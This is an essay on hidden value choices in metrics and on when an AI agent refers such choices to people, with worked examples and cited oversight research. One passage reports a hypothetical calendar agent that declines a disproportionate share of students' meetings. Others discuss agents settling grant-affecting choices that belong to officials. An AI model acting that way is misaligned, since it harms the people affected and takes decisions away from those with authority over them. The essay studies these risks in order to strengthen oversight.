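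Harper and colleagues argue that relying only on the ratio implicitly treats equality as all that matters, because the ratio doesn't reflect how many people die. That warning is fair, but it applies to the difference too. Death rates of 110 and 104 per thousand differ by 6, as do rates of 10 and 4. There is also a good argument for using the ratio as a demanding test of progress. When both groups' death rates are falling, the ratio falls only if the worse-off group's rate falls by a larger percentage, and the difference then falls too.

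Someone who has settled on a ratio still has to choose whether to compare survival or deaths. In the table, survivors per thousand rise from 980 to 990 in group A and from 990 to 996 in group B. The ratio of group B's survival rate to group A's falls from 1.010 to 1.006, so relative inequality in survival shrinks, even though relative inequality in deaths grows. Kjellsson, Gerdtham and Petrie, in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Health Inequality Measurements*, warn that people can easily present whichever measure best supports their conclusion.

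Harper and colleagues give a starker example in which four equally large groups have smoking rates of 50%, 40%, 30% and 10%. The third group's rate then rises to 40%. An index that compares each group with the healthiest one shows inequality rising by 11%. If the index compares each group with the average instead, it shows inequality falling by 7%, even though more people smoke and nobody's health is better.

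They also compared life expectancy across American counties around 1970 and 2000. Inequality rose by 21% on a measure that counts every county equally and fell by 10% on one that weights counties by population. The two measures also differ in other ways, so the weighting may not explain the whole reversal. But choosing between them still involves deciding whether a Vermont county of about 20,000 people should count as much as Los Angeles County, which has 10 million.

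### Value choices, factual bets, errors and conventions

If people who knew all the relevant facts could still reasonably disagree about a technical choice, that suggests the choice depends on values. A change in the result isn't enough to show this, since a bug can change the result too.

| Kind of choice | How to recognise it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Value choice | People who agree on the facts could still disagree | Filling Boston's reserved school places first or last |
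| Factual bet | Better data would settle it | Assuming that refused loan applicants would not have repaid |
| Error | It defeats the purpose on any reasonable reading | A parser that can't read "The answer is (B)." |
| Convention | Changing it affects nobody | Scaling both halves of California's pollution score to 10 instead of 100 |

Clinic C is harder to classify. Its true satisfaction figure is a factual matter that a new survey could settle. But if the authority has to award the grants before then, the agent's guess also determines which mistake to risk. A low guess might deny C a grant it deserves, and a high one might take a grant from another clinic. This is another case of inductive risk. A factual guess involves a value choice when someone has to act before the facts are known and the possible mistakes would hurt different people.

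Some technical choices combine a factual guess with a policy decision. Data on Sarah Lawrence's students could show whether the low SAT score assumed for the college was accurate, but not whether discouraging other colleges from hiding bad figures would justify treating Sarah Lawrence unfairly.

Whether something is an error can also depend on the metric's purpose, as with the percentiles in California's index. If nobody has decided whether the index should measure how severe problems are or how many there are, a programmer who "corrects" the percentiles makes a value choice.

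Conventions can stop being harmless when circumstances change. For example, the order of rows in a file affects nobody until two clinics tie for the last grant and the software funds whichever is listed first.

### If everything is value-laden, is the label useless?

Johnson concludes that algorithms cannot be value-free even in principle. A sceptic could object that if this is true of every algorithm, it doesn't help anyone decide which choices need attention. But Johnson's claim covers only programs that use real data and affect people. Douglas also argues that scientists needn't weigh the social consequences of a mistake if the chance of one is negligible, or if it would affect nobody outside their field, as in research on the properties of atom beams.

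Much of the remaining disagreement comes from using "value-laden" in different senses. Ward, in *What does it mean to say that science is value-laden?*, separates four:

- Values justify the choice.
- Values motivate the person who makes it.
- Someone's values influence the choice, perhaps without the chooser knowing.
- The choice helps or harms something people value.

Boston's processing order affected where hundreds of children went to school. It weakened the priority for nearby children, and so favoured one side in the debate over neighbourhood schools, although there is no sign that anyone chose it for that reason.

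The label "value choice" is useful if it covers only choices that change who gains or loses and that neither the facts nor the specification can settle. Justifying such a choice requires a value judgement, even if the implementer didn't consciously make one. This definition includes Boston's processing order but excludes the parser bug and the scaling of California's index. Applying the label to every choice that affects people would be too broad, because it would include bugs.

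Random choices are a test case for this definition. Ward describes a debate about whether scientists could avoid value judgements by flipping a coin whenever the evidence leaves several options open. The philosopher Gregor Betz thinks they could, while P. D. Magnus objects that deciding to flip a coin is itself a practical, value-driven choice. Ward answers that a coin flip can remove values from the scientist's motives for picking one option, but it can't stop that option from affecting people. The flip also gives no reason to prefer the result.

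A lender doesn't need a moral view to choose a random seed for training its credit model, but seed 7 may produce a model that approves Bea for a loan, and seed 8 one that approves Finn instead. The lender makes a value choice when it lets the seed determine who gets the loan. A city can defend a school lottery because it gives children with equal claims an equal chance. The lender can't assume that its seed does the same for applicants, since 90% of the possible seeds might produce models that refuse Bea.

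### Does following the specifier's intention add any values?

The values in a system often belong to the people who asked for it rather than the implementer. If a dean wants three indicators to have equal influence, an analyst who adjusts their scales is carrying out the dean's wishes, even if the dean doesn't know what a standard deviation is.

But the specifier may have no intention on the point. Suppose the health authority never considered what to do about a missing survey. If it has always penalised clinics that fail to report, the agent can reasonably predict that it would do so again, and that prediction is a factual claim about the authority. But if officials would first have to weigh fairness to clinic C against the risk that other clinics will hide bad results, and could decide either way, there is no intention to predict yet, and an agent that picks a rule makes that value choice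 for them.

A specification can also be vague because the people who wrote it disagreed. In a 2024 essay for Issues in Science and Technology, C. Thi Nguyen cites the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry's point that producing a single ranking takes political compromises and judgement calls, which the final number hides. Nguyen also quotes the historian Theodore Porter, who called quantification "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide".

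Suppose half the authority's board cares mainly about survival and the other half mainly about satisfaction, and "equal weight" was the only wording both would accept. With clinics A, B and D, a plain average puts A first, which pleases the members who care about satisfaction, while min-max scaling puts B first, which pleases the others. Each side can sincerely claim that its method is what "equal" meant. The board has no shared intention for the agent to follow, so either method favors one side in a way the board never agreed to.

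The Boston school committee compromised on a 50-50 split, but it probably didn't leave the processing order vague on purpose, since people in the later debate were surprised to learn that the order mattered. California's legislature left "disadvantaged communities" undefined, but it gave a public agency the legal authority to define the term. Vague wording alone doesn't give the same authority to a contractor or AI agent that writes the code.

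An implementer can at least keep such a choice visible. Johnson describes a method by James Johndrow and Kristian Lum for making predictions of reoffending independent of race. The method limits how much the predictions may differ between racial groups, and they set that limit at zero. They explain why they chose this standard of fairness and leave "policymakers and ethicists" to judge whether it is the right one.

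## Which choices an AI agent should take to a human

An agent that never referred value choices to a human would keep making decisions that belong to someone else, but referring all of them would save its user little work. The agent can instead ask only when the answer is worth the interruption, or only when the choice changes who gets what. The people it works for can also settle some choices before it starts, and it can make others itself and report them.

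### When is a question worth asking?

Decision theorists compare the cost of a question with the value of the information it brings. In the simplest case, an agent should ask if

p × L > c

where p is the chance that its best guess is wrong, L is the loss from a wrong guess, and c is the cost of asking, including the user's time and any delay. Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of guessing wrong, a wrong guess would cost 100, and a question costs 10. Guessing has an expected loss of 30, so the agent should ask. With these costs, it should ask whenever its chance of error is above 10%. If every option leads to the same result, a wrong guess costs nothing and no question is worth asking.

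The rule depends on the accuracy of the agent's estimates. An overconfident agent that put its chance of error at 5% would expect to lose only 5 and wouldn't ask. The loss also has to include harm to people other than the user, since a clinic that misses a grant loses money even if the health authority never notices the mistake.

An agent's guess about a value choice is wrong if the officials with authority over that choice would have rejected it. If they have no preference yet, the main reason to ask them is that the decision is theirs, and the formula leaves out this reason.

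The formula also treats each question separately, although one person may oversee several agents. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models agents that compete for one person's attention. Each agent lacks one piece of information. It can search existing records, do work that doesn't depend on the missing information, or send the human a question. The human is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. An agent can keep searching after it asks, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer.

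Each failed search makes it less likely that the records contain the answer. Suppose they contain it with probability r, and a search finds an answer that is there with probability s. After k failed searches, the next one succeeds with probability

r × s × (1 − s)^k / (1 − r + r × (1 − s)^k)

If r is 0.6 and s is 0.5, the chance of success is 30% for the first search, 21% after one failure and 4% after four.

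For a single agent with no other work left, the best policy sets two thresholds for the number of failed searches. At one, the agent stops searching and asks the human. At the other, an agent that has already asked stops searching while it waits. In the paper's example, each period of delay costs 1, each reply costs 1, each search costs 0.1, and the human is available half the time. A successful search during the wait saves 3, the cost of the reply plus an expected delay of two periods. Searching is therefore worthwhile while its chance of success is above one in 30, so the waiting agent stops searching after five failures. The threshold for asking depends on the cost of interrupting the human.

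| Cost of sending the question | Failed searches before asking |
|---|---|
| up to 1.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 8 | 3 |
| 60 | 6 |

If the authority has never decided how to treat missing surveys, its records can't contain the answer, so an agent that can't continue without the answer should ask at once instead of searching them.

An agent can also have reason to ask early when it has other work to do, because the human can reply while it works. In one of the paper's examples, the human has a 50% chance of having to answer, and adding one unit of work raises that chance to 75%, even though the agent behaves optimally in both cases. Wang and colleagues conclude that the number of questions an agent asks is a poor measure of how well it uses people's attention.

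Which question the human should answer first depends on all the questions waiting. Suppose one task is urgent but its answer is probably in the records, and another is less urgent but its answer probably isn't. If no other tasks are waiting, the human should answer the urgent one first. If a third task arrives that only the human can resolve, it can be better to start with the second, because the urgent task's agent will probably find its own answer and leave the human free for the third. So a priority score based on each task alone can't always give the right order.

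The researchers' method estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. Over 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, its average cost was within 0.07% of the lowest possible, and 18% to 31% below that of three simple rules for when to ask. In a trial with language-model agents that chose suppliers, it had or tied for the lowest average cost in all four settings.

The model assumes that agents never act on a guess, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. An agent that ranks clinics can always guess and finish the task. The model is therefore more useful for deciding when to ask a question, and which agent's question comes first, than for deciding whether to ask about a hidden choice at all.

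### Which choices change who gets what?

An agent can ask a human fewer questions by first checking which choices matter. It runs a multiverse analysis, which computes the metric under each of the defensible options, and refers a choice to a human only if that choice changes who gains or loses.

Suppose the authority ranks all five clinics, A to E, and can afford two grants. Clinic C still has no satisfaction figure, and the agent could use either plain averages or min-max scaling. The following clinics would receive grants.

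| Treatment of C's missing figure | Plain average | Min-max scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Average only the available figure | A and C | A and C |
| Fill in the mean of the other clinics | A and C | A and C |
| Fill in the lowest observed value | A, with B and E tied | A and B |
| Fill in zero | A, with B and E tied | A and B |

A gets a grant in all eight versions and D in none, so the choices affect only who gets the other grant. The scaling method matters only if C doesn't get a grant, so the agent should first ask how to treat C. If the authority could afford five grants, the agent wouldn't need to ask about any of these choices.

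In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023) ran a much larger analysis of this kind. They built models to predict which Americans on low incomes have public health insurance. They varied nine design decisions, such as whether to scale the data and how to group incomes, and trained a model for each of the 61,440 combinations. They measured each model's unfairness as the largest gap in error rates between any two racial groups. Scores range from 0 (no gap) to 1 (the largest possible gap).

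The models' scores covered the whole range from 0 to 1 and were only weakly related to accuracy. Two decisions explained about three quarters of the variation.

| Source of variation | Share explained |
|---|---|
| How to divide the data into training and test sets | 37.5% |
| Interaction between that division and the cut-off | 31.3% |
| The cut-off for turning a predicted risk into a yes or no | 8.1% |

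The decision whether to scale the data explained less than 0.5% of the variation on its own. Scaling can matter far more in a composite score, and Simson and colleagues don't claim that the same decisions would matter most in other systems. Still, the result suggests an agent might need to take only a few of its choices to a human.

The test can also take little compute. A random 1% of the combinations, about 600 models, was enough to identify the most influential decisions almost perfectly, although it was less reliable at ranking the minor ones.

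A developer could use the same analysis to make an unfair model look fair. The researchers also evaluated each model in 28 ways without changing it, for example by merging all minority groups into one or testing only on people in Los Angeles. For 94.5% of the models, the unfairness score could change by at least 0.9. Part of this range probably comes from comparing nine racial groups, some of them tiny, and keeping only the largest gap, but the choice of test could clearly still hide unfairness. Simson and colleagues therefore warn against simply picking the combination with the best score, and recommend publishing all the results.

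Testing the options on existing data can also miss a choice's later effects. Scoring C on its one available figure and filling in the mean for the missing one give the grants to the same clinics this year. But the first rule gives more clinics a reason to hide their surveys next year, so the authority might still want to choose between the rules.

### Can the public make these choices?

Once a test has identified the influential choices, someone still has to make them. In *Preventing Harmful Data Practices by using Participatory Input*, Simson, Draxler and colleagues (2025) asked 517 members of the public, most of them recruited through a music website, to make eight decisions about a similar insurance model. The researchers explained each decision and its tradeoffs in language meant for people with no knowledge of machine learning.

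Four of the decisions were about how to design the model, and together they allowed 16,352 different models. The other four were about how to evaluate it. Participants agreed much more on some decisions than on others. When they chose which racial groups' data to use for training, about half picked the same one of 511 combinations. But they split almost evenly on whether fairness meant finding the same share of each group's insured people or making equally reliable predictions for each group, two definitions that also conflicted for COMPAS.

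The researchers trained all 16,352 models and found that the most popular design, which kept every racial group in the data, came close to the best available combinations of accuracy and fairness. *Re-Evaluating the Machine Learning Pipeline to Improve Fairness and Reliability* (Simson, 2026), a dissertation that includes both studies, concludes that public input was particularly effective at preventing developers from leaving groups out. The most popular answer supports this, but the second most popular was to use only the data of people who identify as White. Simson and colleagues think the wording of the introduction may have contributed to the popularity of that answer.

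The participants were not a representative sample, the system was hypothetical, and many people skipped the decisions. The study shows that people without training can give useful answers to some technical questions, but a survey like this can't determine what the public wants.

The researchers also warn that majority votes can reinforce existing imbalances of power. They suggest letting the public rule out unacceptable options and leaving developers to choose among the rest. This would work well for ruling out an option such as excluding a racial group. It would help less with the two definitions of fairness, which had about equal support, so an accountable official would still have to choose between them.

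### Settling choices before the work starts

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) argues that people should do much of their oversight before an agent acts. Approving every action would defeat the purpose of using an agent, while reviewing actions afterward may be too late to prevent harm. In the paper's example, an agent manages a research leader's correspondence and calendar. The agent has a good reason for each meeting it declines, such as an earlier appointment. But students tend to ask at short notice, so over a week it declines a disproportionate number of meetings with students, a pattern the leader would have rejected.

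They propose written instructions with four kinds of content. For the clinic ranking, these might include the following.

| Content | Example |
|---|---|
| Purposes | Fund the clinics that serve their patients best |
| Limits on the agent's authority | Do not exclude a clinic from the ranking |
| Considerations | Do not penalise a clinic because its forms got lost in the post |
| Triggers for escalation | Stop if a defensible alternative would change who gets a grant |

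The last instruction is especially useful because officials don't have to foresee every empty cell or tie. But it works only if something tests the alternatives, and agents seldom ask about gaps that don't stop them from finishing. Having a separate program run the test would therefore be safer than relying on the agent to notice the problem. Baum and colleagues also include external monitors that hand control back to a human.

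They expect people to revise the instructions after inspecting the agent's work, since nobody can list every relevant consideration in advance. They think people should postpone using a high-risk agent if current technology can't make it follow such instructions and leave a record that people can check.

Instructions will always have gaps. Under the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, human agents have implied authority to do what they "reasonably understand" the task to require (Riedl and Desai, 2025, *AI Agents and the Law*). Someone told to send a document by overnight mail can choose the courier. If the limit is $100 and the document has to arrive by 10 a.m., the agent could probably choose a $95 service over a less dependable $75 one. An agent who spent $150 without authority would have to pay the extra $50.

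By the same reasoning, an AI agent could choose the ranking's file format, or apply a rule the authority has always used for missing surveys. The agent would have a much weaker case for treating a request for a ranking as permission to decide whether C gets a grant.

Riedl and Desai caution that software agents differ from human ones. A court can't make a program pay damages for doing something it wasn't authorized to do, so the program lacks one of the incentives that restrain human agents. Human agents also owe loyalty to the person they represent. In the clinic case, the agent would represent the authority, so agency law offers little help in deciding what the agent owes the clinics.

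### Making the choice and disclosing it

For less important choices, an agent can decide for itself and tell the user what it assumed. OpenAI's guidance to its models allows both asking and deciding. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) tells models to consider which actions are "sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent and goals" and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that agents should fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling side effects.

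The blogger thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists a more direct guideline from an earlier version of the spec: "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate." OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* also mentions clarifying assumptions and uncertain details to help users make their own decisions.

Under this guidance, the model judges when it is appropriate to ask a question. The focus on side effects helps when an agent might delete the wrong file, but it is less likely to help when a ranking contains a hidden choice. For example, skipping C's empty cell affects nothing outside the table until the authority awards the grants.

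*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes Anthropic's approach as emphasising user input at the start and letting the agent return to the user later. A user who doesn't know about the empty cell can't give instructions about it at the start, so this approach also depends on the agent recognising the choice.

A disclosure has to include a choice's consequences to be useful. "Missing values were skipped" would be accurate, but few officials would realise how much that choice mattered. A better note would add that C gets a grant only because the agent ignored C's missing survey, and that B and E would have tied for that grant if the agent had assumed a low figure. The officials also need to see the note before they award the money.

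In *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a system that lets users change the choices behind an answer. If someone asks whether we should fear death, for example, it might offer a choice between seeing death as total annihilation and seeing it as a transition to something else, then show how each view leads to a different answer. It also checks whether the list of options is complete. In a small study with 15 participants, people said the system helped them see and understand the decisions behind an answer. The study covered philosophy, poetry and guidelines for AI behaviour rather than data analysis, but a similar display could let an official change the rule for C and immediately see the effect on the grants.

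The EU's AI Act requires some documentation for high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 10 covers design choices, steps such as cleaning and combining data, and assumptions about what the data measure. The technical documentation must also explain the main design choices and the assumptions behind them. This documentation is mainly for regulators, so a rejected borrower would not necessarily learn how the lender treated a blank field. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system can understand its capacities and limitations.

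The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the starting date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to as late as December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. The Act might not cover the agent in the clinic example, because that agent ranks organisations rather than people.

### Four choices in the clinic ranking

Suppose again that asking a question counts as a loss of 10 and giving a grant to the wrong clinic as a loss of 100. The agent plans to fill in the mean for C, which would give C a grant, and estimates a 30% chance that the authority would disagree. The satisfaction data also come in two columns, one for staff and one for waiting times.

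| Choice | Worth asking? | Changes the grants? | Possible advance instruction | What to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C's missing figure | yes, 30 against 10 | yes | ask the clinic, then use an agreed estimate | C's grant depends on an estimate |
| Weight of the two satisfaction columns | no, the request settles it | yes | satisfaction counts for half in total | how the agent combined the columns |
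| Scaling method | only if C misses out | only if C misses out | how much satisfaction one more survivor is worth | the result under each method |
| Tie between B and E | only if C misses out | only if C misses out | higher survival wins, or a lottery | the tie and the rule used |

The agent doesn't always need to ask about a choice that changes the result, and the weight is an example. If the agent gave all three columns equal weight, satisfaction would count twice as much as survival, and E would beat C for the second grant by 82.7 to 82.3. But the authority has already asked for equal weight on satisfaction and survival, so the agent should combine the two satisfaction columns before it applies the weights, without asking.

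If the tie arises, it is worth asking about, because choosing between B and E at random would have an expected loss of 50. Asking about C and the tie together would cost 20. Asking about C first, and about the tie only if C is not selected, would cost 13 on average, because there is a 30% chance that the agent would need the second answer.

But waiting would let the officials choose a tie-breaking rule that favoured the clinic they preferred, because they would already know that the tie was between B and E. Agreeing on the rule before seeing the results would prevent this and may well be worth the extra effort.

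### Too many questions and too little thought

People who receive too many questions may stop reading them. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users who repeatedly approve an agent's requests stop paying close attention to them. They also argue that long use of automated systems weakens the skills needed for oversight. Some of their evidence comes from other kinds of automation, and they describe the evidence on AI agents as still emerging. Even so, their evidence is a good reason not to treat every approval as a considered decision.

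An agent that tested which choices matter would ask fewer questions. In the clinic example, it would need to ask only one question before it could tell whether the scaling method and the tie mattered.

Even an official who is asked only one question can answer it carelessly. Mitchell and colleagues cite research showing that people often accept an automated suggestion even when it is wrong, and are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own view. The agent should therefore describe the options without recommending one, at least until the official has made a first choice. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend adding pauses to the software, training overseers to recognise fatigue, and rotating them to keep them attentive.

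The agent's wording can also influence the answer. "Should C's empty cell be left out of the average?" sounds like a routine question about data cleaning. "Should C get a grant even though its patients' satisfaction is unknown?" concerns the same choice, but an official might well answer it differently. The agent also decides which options to mention, and people rarely think of specific alternatives they haven't seen.

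A standard format for questions would limit this influence. It could require the agent to list every option it tested, in random order, with the effect of each. To discourage favouritism, the questions could describe clinics without naming them, for example as "a clinic with high survival and no satisfaction survey". The format wouldn't reveal options the agent had overlooked, so a second agent or a statistician could check the list before it reached the official.

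### Who has the right to answer?

The person using the agent may not have the authority to make the decision. An analyst at the health authority could start the agent and receive its question about C, but the board decides how to award grants. An instruction to "ask the user" would then leave a decision about public money to the analyst, who has no right to make it. The advance instructions should specify who can answer each kind of question.

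Even the board's decision affects clinics and patients who had no part in it. Baum and colleagues say that affected people should be able to challenge what an agent does. To do so, they need access to its reasons, a recognised right to object and the resources to use that right. Better software can provide the reasons, but the right and the resources depend on institutions.

Consulting affected people doesn't necessarily give them any power. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) reviewed 80 papers on participatory AI and found that most projects asked people about particular settings instead of letting them make key design decisions. *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020) argues that developers should recognise taking part in design as work, and warns of "participation-washing". An authority that asked patients to choose between two scaling methods, after deciding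 alone what to measure, would be open to that criticism.

In the clinic example, the authority could start by contacting C, which may have the missing survey or be able to explain why it never ran one. If C has the survey, nobody needs to estimate the figure. If it doesn't, the board would at least learn, before choosing a rule, whether the forms were lost or the result was hidden, and C would have had a chance to object.
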